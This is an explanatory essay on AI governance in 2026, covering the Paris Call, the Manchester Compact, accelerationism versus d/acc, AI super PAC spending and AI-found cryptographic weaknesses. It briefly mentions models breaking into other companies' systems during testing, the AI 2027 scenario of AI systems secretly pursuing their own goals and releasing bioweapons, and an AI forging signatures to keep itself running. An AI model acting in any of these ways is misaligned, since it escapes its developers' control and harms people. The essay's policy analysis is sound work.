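On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models "during training and internal use", which is when the summer's incidents occurred. Signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating models, faster alerts about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. But developers have to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no common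 limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise.

The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks enforcement power. It may still make later rules easier to write, because companies will find it awkward to call a shutdown mechanism impractical after promising to build one.

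Britain wants to go further when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should have good reason to trust that AI serves useful purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

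Nobody has agreed to the compact yet. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the compact needs both the United States and China. Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare companies rules that soon change, but it means Britain is asking other countries for safeguards it has not written into its own law.

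Two leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have suggested something closer to a red line on capability. They want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

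The plan needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model reads N words in order and assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th word before seeing it, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that assigned every correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, the same as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words.

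Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a cap on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so the cap might slow one route to dangerous abilities and speed up another.

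Kaplan's criticism is a serious problem for this measure, but less so for the idea of agreed limits. Developers could combine several measures, including tests of what a model can do in practice. A combination would be harder to game, though developers would have more to argue about whenever a model came close to a limit.

### Do rules come too late, and who shapes them?

AI often changes faster than governments can hire people to oversee it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of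 AI, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement gave the EU more time without fixing this. Supporters of control can answer that general duties stay useful longer than detailed ones. For example, a duty to report serious accidents does not become obsolete with each new model, as long as lawmakers define "serious" broadly enough.

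Large companies also help write the rules that bind them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The industry also spends heavily on elections to oppose regulation. Rules can also favour big companies because a firm with a large legal department can handle paperwork that would put a small rival out of business. New York's revenue threshold solves much of this second problem by exempting small developers, but it doesn't address lobbying. Lobbying is a reason to have independent evaluators and well-paid public ones, because officials who know little about a model have to trust whoever built it.

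### Should federal law override the states?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and the education company Coursera, thinks the states are regulating AI too soon. In a July 2025 letter in his newsletter, *The Batch*, he regretted that Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The proposal was a form of *federal pre-emption*, in which national law overrides state law. Ng argued that lobbyists are most likely to get anti-competitive rules passed while a technology is new and poorly understood. He wrote that some businesses exaggerate its dangers to get laws that hold back open-source competitors. He argued that a moratorium would give regulators time to learn which risks are real.

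Ng has also argued that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot guarantee that every buyer will use it safely. The comparison fits many harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool that a company builds from a general model. It fits the 2026 incidents badly, because nobody had turned those models into a harmful product. The models got into other companies' systems while their own developers were testing them.

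The existing state laws are fairly similar. California's SB 53 inspired those in New York and Illinois, and all three concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies still have reason to dislike a patchwork of state laws, since they could have 15 days to report an accident in California but 72 hours to report the same accident in New York. A developer can usually satisfy both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) also proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

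A single federal law would be simpler, and many supporters of control would welcome one at least as strict as the states' laws. They object to pre-empting those laws without replacing them. Regulators learn about AI partly from the reports that state laws require, so a moratorium would remove one of the main ways they gain the understanding that Ng wants them to have first.

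## Why do some argue that faster AI progress is itself the benefit?

Ng wants lawmakers to wait until they understand AI better. Accelerationists go further and treat delay itself as a harm, so they want to speed up AI in general without first identifying beneficial uses.

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He later turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and had made AI risk one of its main causes. "We decided to troll them a bit", Verdon recalled in a March 2023 conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023).

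The best-known case for acceleration is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he would profit from the policies he recommends. This financial interest is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not make them wrong.

### The argument from past progress

Andreessen argues that economic growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He lists problems technology has already solved, such as starvation (the Green Revolution in farming) and isolation (the internet). He expects AI to help with nearly all the problems that remain, because he sees it as a "universal problem solver".

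Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. Everyone else gets the other 98 percent, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic".

History strongly suggests that technology has made people better off overall, but it is weaker evidence for leaving technology to the market. Governments and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the Green Revolution, and the US military funded the research behind the internet. Nordhaus's figure also gives a reason to doubt Andreessen's conclusion, because an inventor who keeps 2 percent of the value will pass up many inventions that are worth making. This is a standard argument for subsidies.

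### What does a delay cost?

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Suppose AI helps researchers develop a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a slowdown delays it by two years. About 200,000 people die whom it would have saved. The total stays about the same if doctors adopt the treatment gradually, as long as each stage of adoption is also delayed by two years.

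The figure holds only if slowing AI by two years delays the treatment by two years. But clinical trials and building factories also take time, and AI may speed up only part of the work. If the treatment arrived six months late, 50,000 lives would be lost. A ban limited to superintelligence might not delay it at all. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked who actually wanted to slow medical AI, and also asked about the lives that AI might end.

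Those lives belong in the calculation. Let D be the delay in years, L the lives the treatment saves each year, and N the number of people a possible AI disaster would kill. If the slowdown lowers the probability of that disaster by p, it saves p × N lives on average and costs D × L. It breaks even when

p = (D × L) / N

For a disaster that killed all 8 billion people, p would be 200,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 40,000. Anyone who thinks a two-year slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction by more than that should accept the delay, even if they give no weight to future generations. For a disaster that killed a million people, the slowdown would have to cut the probability by 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from two years.

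The threshold is higher if AI does more good. If AI could prevent 10 million deaths a year, roughly a sixth of all deaths worldwide, a two-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 400. If developers wasted the extra time, or less careful rivals used it to catch up, p, the reduction in risk, could be zero or negative, and the delay would cause deaths without making extinction less likely. Someone who accepts Andreessen's premise that delay kills people can still favour a pause if they think p is above the threshold. Most of the disagreement is about p, which nobody knows how to measure well.

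### Do markets select the good uses?

The main objection to general acceleration is that when people explore a technology faster, they find its harmful uses sooner as well as its good ones.

Accelerationists reply that competition and consumer choice select the useful technologies. Andreessen draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge about what people need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so no central planner can gather it all. A company that sells something useless loses its customers and has to improve or close, whereas a planner who backs the wrong technology may never find out.

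An early e/acc text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, bases a similar argument on physics and biology. It starts with the theory that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use more energy. On this view, life, intelligence and capitalism all result from the same process, and e/acc aims to advance it. The notes also cite Fisher's theorem of natural selection, describing it as the claim that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They conclude that over-regulation slows progress by reducing variety.

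But "fitness" in biology means success at reproducing, which need not be good for anyone else. An addictive app, for example, can succeed in a market even if it is bad for its users. Selection also works by eliminating failures, which is fine when the failure is one start-up among thousands, but not when it could destroy everyone else too. The notes express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, so their idea of success does not require humans to flourish. They also appeal to the "will of the universe", but a process can be natural without being good. One reader compared this appeal to a doctor leaving a cancer untreated because the patient's body will return nutrients to the ecosystem.

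Hayek's argument is stronger because it does not depend on this physics. It works well when buyers can judge a product and bear the consequences of choosing badly. For example, a programmer whose AI assistant writes broken code will soon switch to another. But the argument works badly for externalities, because the harm falls on people other than the buyers. Hugging Face could not have prevented the July break-in by choosing products more carefully. Drivers bought leaded petrol for decades although it poisoned the air, and governments had to step in to get rid of it.

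Regulators make mistakes too, and they rarely hear from the people a blocked product would have helped. This is a good reason to be wary of bans, but it does not show that speeding everything up improves the mix of what gets built. Some economists argue that markets misdirect innovation, for example toward replacing workers. Buterin's d/acc, partly a response to e/acc, shares e/acc's optimism but calls for choosing which technologies to speed up.

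### Does wider use make AI safer?

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a different argument for speed in The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He writes that nobody worked out the safety problems of the printing press or the computer in advance, and nobody could have. People dealt with problems as they arose. Printing led to some dangerous books but was still a great benefit. Cowen thinks developers should likewise release AI systems, see what goes wrong and improve them.

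This is a good description of how companies fix visible faults. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, millions of users will find the error faster than a small team of testers. But some faults survive heavy use, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD did. Accelerationists can fairly point out that finding it took a more capable AI.

Cowen's approach also requires early failures to be visible and survivable, as the break-ins of summer 2026 were. Kokotajlo fears hidden failures that people would not survive. Cowen cited rising stock markets as evidence that the end of the world was not near, but this evidence is weak because investors could not profit from correctly predicting human extinction.

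### From an online community to political committees

In 2023 and 2024, programmers, start-up founders and investors added "e/acc" to their online profiles. By 2026 the community had reportedly faded and few people still used the label, though this is based on the impressions of people who followed it, since nobody seems to have counted. One explanation is that e/acc lost its appeal as a rebellion once everyone agreed that AI mattered. Optimism also became harder to sustain as people began to worry about their jobs.

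Organisations with far more money took up some of its aims. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker by the writer Molly White, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million together.

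| Organisation | Role in the network |
| --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Lead committee, which passes money to others |
| Think Big | Spends on races involving Democrats |
| American Mission | Supports Republicans |
| Building the Future | Supports candidates who favour data centres |
| Build American AI | Non-profit that runs advertising and recruits supporters, and need not name its donors |

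Citation Needed counts $80.8 million raised by the committees and $37.6 million spent across 50 races. The network had already claimed more than $140 million in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total includes affiliated groups, so some of the difference may be money that Build American AI does not have to disclose. Meta has its own committees, mostly for state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists four, two of which held a combined $65 million they had not yet spent.

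Leading the Future's demands are much more modest than e/acc's. It mainly wants one national framework that overrides stricter state laws. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) notes that the group even supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, after Governor Hochul weakened it. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so AI companies are funding both sides.

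### How to tell a movement from an industry campaign

Build American AI announced in February that it had more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, a little over a dollar per name. PauseAI had spent about as much on everything it had done since 2023. Build American AI's advertisements asked people for their contact details to help America "beat China". Some called on Congress to act, which a reader could easily take as a call for stricter rules.

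The supporters can be real even though the group paid for advertisements. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported that they were signing petitions and calling congressional offices, though not donating. Better tests of a movement are who chose its demands, whether supporters could change them, and how much would continue if the largest donors left. The e/acc community of 2023 looks like a movement by these tests, because people joined without being recruited and argued about what it stood for. Build American AI looks like an industry campaign that has found some real sympathisers.

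Hidden money is another warning sign. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* described a campaign linked to Build American AI that reportedly paid influencers to promote American AI. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

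The same questions apply to the other side. Transformer points out that Public First's non-profit arm presented itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

### What the money achieved in the 2026 midterms

CNBC reported that by July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. Such numbers are less impressive than they look. The network is modelled on cryptocurrency committees, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that those committees spread small sums across races their candidates were going to win anyway, which rewards allies and raises the success rate.

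The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but his defeat is weak evidence that voters wanted faster AI progress, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that Lasher rebuffed both sides.

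After that the committees became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the November races, Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, with $5.2 million by Citation Needed's count. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

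Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. But Republicans did badly overall, and they tend to favour data centres more than Democrats do. Stan (2026) adds in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans in the closest races lost whichever side of the AI industry had backed them. This suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. The local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought because people voted directly on data centres, which they rejected in 40 of the 41 measures.

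Build American AI had already adjusted its message. In August it said that new data centres "must benefit communities first", according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), and it praised Texas for making companies pay for what they consume. The campaign had to promise the benefits to everyone else that Andreessen's manifesto treats as a natural result of growth.

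AI money in politics may still prove effective, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that it was clearly not working. Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency, after the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily in 2024. Leading the Future also wants a federal law, and it needs the votes of whoever won, including the many safe incumbents it supported.

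## Can building protective technology first make AI safer?

Someone can share the accelerationists' hopes for technology and still care which technologies arrive first. A vaccine saves far more lives if it is ready before the pandemic, and a software fix helps a bank most if it comes before thieves find the flaw. *Differential technology development* means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it.

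### How the idea developed

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues for this strategy on the grounds that bans are unreliable. If a technology is possible and profitable, somebody will probably build it, because no government can watch everyone. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for something like a self-copying microscopic robot, where a single breach could kill everyone. Bostrom thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted them to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

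In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) finds this too dismissive of bans. He points out that a lock on the front door is worth having even though a determined burglar can get past it. Bans have a mixed record. According to Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a treaty banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, but American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Bans work best on technologies that need large, visible facilities and that few people want. Training a frontier model still requires such facilities, but many people want the result, and anyone can copy an open-weight model.

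Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed Bostrom's principle into advice for governments, funders and companies. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology:

- *Safety technology* changes the risky technology itself. An example is the electronic lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.
- *Defensive technology* leaves the risky technology as it is and protects people from it. A vaccine can protect people from an engineered virus, whoever made the virus.
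- *Substitute technology* provides the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals do.

For AI, alignment research is a safety technology, and fixing software an AI could attack is a defensive technology. A narrow tool that does the job of a more autonomous system could be a substitute. None of these helps if people bypass it. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on nuclear weapons and may have set the codes to all zeros.

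The strategy requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, but say the approach is no substitute for broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), renamed the idea but kept both requirements.

Funding can greatly change when a technology arrives. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more, though each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Sandberg expects cheaper gains in neglected fields and where engineers can improve something that already works, and he says a lack of glamour is often a good sign.

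Because one willing funder is enough, protective projects also have the odds on their side. Suppose n people decide independently whether to go ahead with a project, and each has a probability q of doing so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 20 people each have an independent 10 percent chance of going ahead with a project, the chance that at least one does is about 88 percent. Somebody will therefore probably run a dangerous experiment even though each person is unlikely to, and somebody will probably fund a new vaccine even though most funders turn it down.

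### What d/acc adds

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the principle into a programme with followers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he called his alternative "d/acc", a play on e/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Bostrom had given equal weight to slowing dangerous technologies, but Buterin emphasised building protective ones, in ways that don't require trusting a powerful authority to run them.

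He divides defence into four areas:

| Area | What it protects against | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | War, disasters and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of essential goods |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, fast vaccines, early detection of outbreaks |
| Cyber | Attacks on computers and data | Secure chips, programs that run in isolation from one another |
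| Informational | Deception and manipulation | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Buterin separates the cyber and informational areas by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone thinks a thief who breaks into a digital wallet is in the wrong, but people often disagree about which political claims are misleading. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, deals with this by showing a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve of it, so no central office has to decide what is true.

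Buterin thinks that where defence is easy, people can manage with less central power. Switzerland has kept a very decentralised government partly because its mountains are hard to invade. The anarchist societies of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, also owed much of their independence to the terrain, while the open Eurasian steppe made independence harder to keep. The same should apply to technology. Secure computers give the police less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers, and vaccines that arrive quickly give officials less reason to force people to stay at home.

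He also learned from an experiment in shared funding that groups find it hard to agree on what to punish. The system let people pay to increase a project's grant, and many participants hated his proposal to let them pay to reduce it too. A good defence avoids some of these quarrels because people don't have to agree on whom to stop.

The mountains are suggestive evidence at best, since North Korea's mountains help protect a dictatorship. The argument from technology is stronger because it explains why a government would need intrusive powers less. However, a government that wants those powers anyway can usually find another reason for them.

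By January 2025 a small movement had formed around Buterin's ideas. *d/acc* (2025), his follow-up essay, describes a full day of talks at Ethereum's Devcon conference that brought together people working on vaccines, secure software and better online discussion. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall, pays for open-source work on airborne disease. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, set up a programme for defensive technology inspired by Buterin's first essay, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

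### Buterin's emergency measures

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that building defences is a fine plan if superintelligence is 50 years away, but that if it is only a few years away, somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. In *d/acc* he accepted that this might be true and considered what rules he would support if it were.

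His first choice was liability. He would start with the people who use AI, because they decide what it does. Many of them could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold the companies that develop and offer AI liable. His most unusual proposal is to extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. A company whose servers are broken into might owe damages even though it was a victim. This seems harsh, especially for a hospital or a volunteer project with no money for security, but it would give every owner of a computer or a biology laboratory a reason to pay for defence.

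If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would keep running only if it received weekly digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so no government could exempt its own machines. Laptops and phones would not need the chip.

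Liability is a form of control, and the soft pause would be a temporary prohibition, so Buterin does not think support is always enough. But he calls both stopgaps. He estimates that a laptop can do what a supercomputer could about five years earlier, so limits on large machines only give people time to build defences. Even that may be optimistic, since the essay mainly concerns new chips, and governments would still have to find the ones already in use.

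### What happened to computer security in 2026

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology does more to make attacking or defending easier and cheaper. AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so a lot depends on who gets it first and how quickly they can use what it finds.

Project Glasswing gave defenders that head start. A head start of h days protects a system only if

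f + r + u < h

where f is the number of days it takes to find a flaw, r the number to write a repair and u the number until users install it. AI has greatly reduced f, but it has done much less for r and u, as the overloaded open-source maintainers found.

Repairing most of the flaws may also help less than it seems. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding each one. By the earlier formula, they have a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one. If defenders repair 90, the chance is still 40 percent. Defenders therefore gain most when they remove nearly every serious flaw, which is easier in new software than in a decades-old system that operators are afraid to switch off. Glasswing's results cannot show how many attacks it prevented, because nobody knows which flaws attackers would have found.

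Developers can also give defenders more access to a powerful model than they give the public, without first training a purely defensive model. In November, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

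Releasing two versions does not show that Fable's safeguards will withstand a skilled attacker, or that Anthropic can recognise every dishonest applicant. It also fits only half of Buterin's programme, because Anthropic decides who counts as a defender and a government can interfere with access, as the export controls in June showed. A small hospital or a volunteer programmer may need the stronger version as much as a bank does, but find it harder to get.

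#### The withdrawal of HAWK

In 2026 AI also began to break the mathematics that security depends on. Sandberg had called new encryption a clear example of differential technology development. Cryptographers expect large quantum computers to be able to break nearly all current encryption one day, so they are designing replacements before those machines exist.

HAWK, one of these replacements, was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check, for example, that a software update comes from the company that claims to have sent it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

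Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps an attack needs. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for instance, would reduce the steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴ and make the attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so there was nothing to patch. If the same discovery had come after millions of devices relied on HAWK, attackers could have used it against them. This is probably the year's best evidence that a discovery's timing can determine whether it helps attackers or defenders.

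The attack on HAWK is still only one case, and a favourable one, because the people who found it wanted to publish it. Criminals or a small state could also afford the $100,000, if they had the model and the expertise. The attack also doesn't show that HAWK's surviving rivals are secure, since an AI can miss a weakness that exists. Even Buterin's soft pause depends on digital signatures. If an AI could forge them, it could give itself permission to keep running.

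#### The December disclosures

On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, and they have not named the affected algorithms or revealed their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

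Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it involved algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. Three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch.

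Cryptographers developed the new standards because they were worried about quantum computers, and the standards now offer a way to avoid a problem that AI found first. Preparing early succeeded here, and it can help even when foresight is imperfect, if the resulting defence works against more than one threat.

But the disclosures also show how easily a head start can be lost. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so others probably can too, and secrecy may not protect anyone for long. Switching every bank, phone and government office to new cryptography will take much longer than announcing the problem. If the weaknesses affect encryption, the switch will also come too late to protect messages that spies have already copied.

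Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that they do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin's price fell sharply anyway. For now, almost everyone has to trust two companies and a few governments, which is the kind of dependence d/acc tries to avoid. Publishing the details could have helped independent defenders but would also have helped attackers.

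### Whom does a defence protect?

A defence protects whatever is behind it, whether or not that deserves protection. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of research that makes AI models harder to manipulate. This can stop a criminal from misusing a model, but it can also stop citizens from disabling the AI a dictator uses to watch them. Strong defences may also encourage aggression, because a government with better bunkers has less to fear from starting a war.

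Nielsen finds a similar problem with the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Many analysts thought the shield would make nuclear war more likely, even though it sounds defensive. The United States might be more willing to strike first if it no longer feared retaliation, and the Soviet Union might do something rash before the shield was ready.

Buterin replies in *My techno-optimism* that ideas such as freedom and equality also have unclear edges, and people still find them useful. That is a good reply where many cases are clear. An air filter in a school, for example, is almost useless to an attacker. AI that finds software flaws is much harder to classify. Funders can reduce the problem by paying for repairs to software as well as better ways to find flaws, since a patched program is less useful to an attacker than a tool that finds flaws.

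Experts can fail to foresee military uses even when they look for them. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that censors saw no military value in his work and let him publish it, and that American engineers then used a translation in developing a stealth bomber. Bostrom's own list from 2002 also looks odd today. He thought superintelligence was worth promoting because it could reduce other dangers, and he recommended surveillance for similar reasons, but many people who worry about AI now see both as major threats.

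Predictions are more reliable when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Gradual change also helps, because people can watch the early effects. Predictions are least reliable for general-purpose technologies such as frontier AI. The strategy is therefore easier to justify when it promotes a specific defence, such as better screening of DNA orders, than when it promotes a powerful AI in the hope that defenders will benefit most.

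### Who will pay?

Markets sometimes produce safety very well. Nielsen gives the example of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in their first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Customers put much less pressure on a company when the harm is slow, hard to measure or borne by strangers.

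Buterin points out in *d/acc* that decentralised defences are especially hard to fund, because a company can charge for a service it controls but can't easily sell a tool that anyone can copy and run without permission. He has therefore spent years on new ways to fund public goods.

One of them is *quadratic funding*, which uses a matching fund to reward projects that many people support. In its ideal form, a project with donations c₁, c₂ and so on receives

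(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A hundred people who give $1 each would bring a project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would bring it only $100. In practice the matching fund is limited, so projects get less than this. Critics also complain that the money goes to popular projects that users see, while the obscure code those projects depend on may get nothing.

In Buterin's newer proposal, *deep funding*, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. This is easier than judging a project's total value, which people do badly. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Anyone can submit an AI model that predicts the comparisons jurors don't make, and the system combines the models to match the jurors' answers as closely as possible.

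These mechanisms may improve how money is spent, but they do not raise more of it. Clean energy shows that long public support can make a safer substitute competitive, but there may be far less time to develop defences against AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, asked why, before the first cases of chatbots encouraging delusions appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. He thinks the world seldom builds defences early and often does little even after a disaster. The new encryption standards are a counterexample, though governments with secrets to protect had an unusually strong motive to pay for them.

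### Would a hostile AI build the defences?

Buterin tested his ideas against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, companies race to build superintelligence, and the leading AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. In 2030, the systems quietly infect most of humanity with biological weapons, then trigger them with a chemical spray.

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin objects that the attackers in the scenario gain astonishing powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If AI can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, he argues, people should also be able to install air filters, ultraviolet lamps and sensors that recognise new viruses.

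He roughly estimates how much such measures could reduce R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Better air might divide it by 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together they would divide it by 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R₀ usually estimated at 12 to 18, so the measures would bring its R₀ down to 1 or less and outbreaks would die out.

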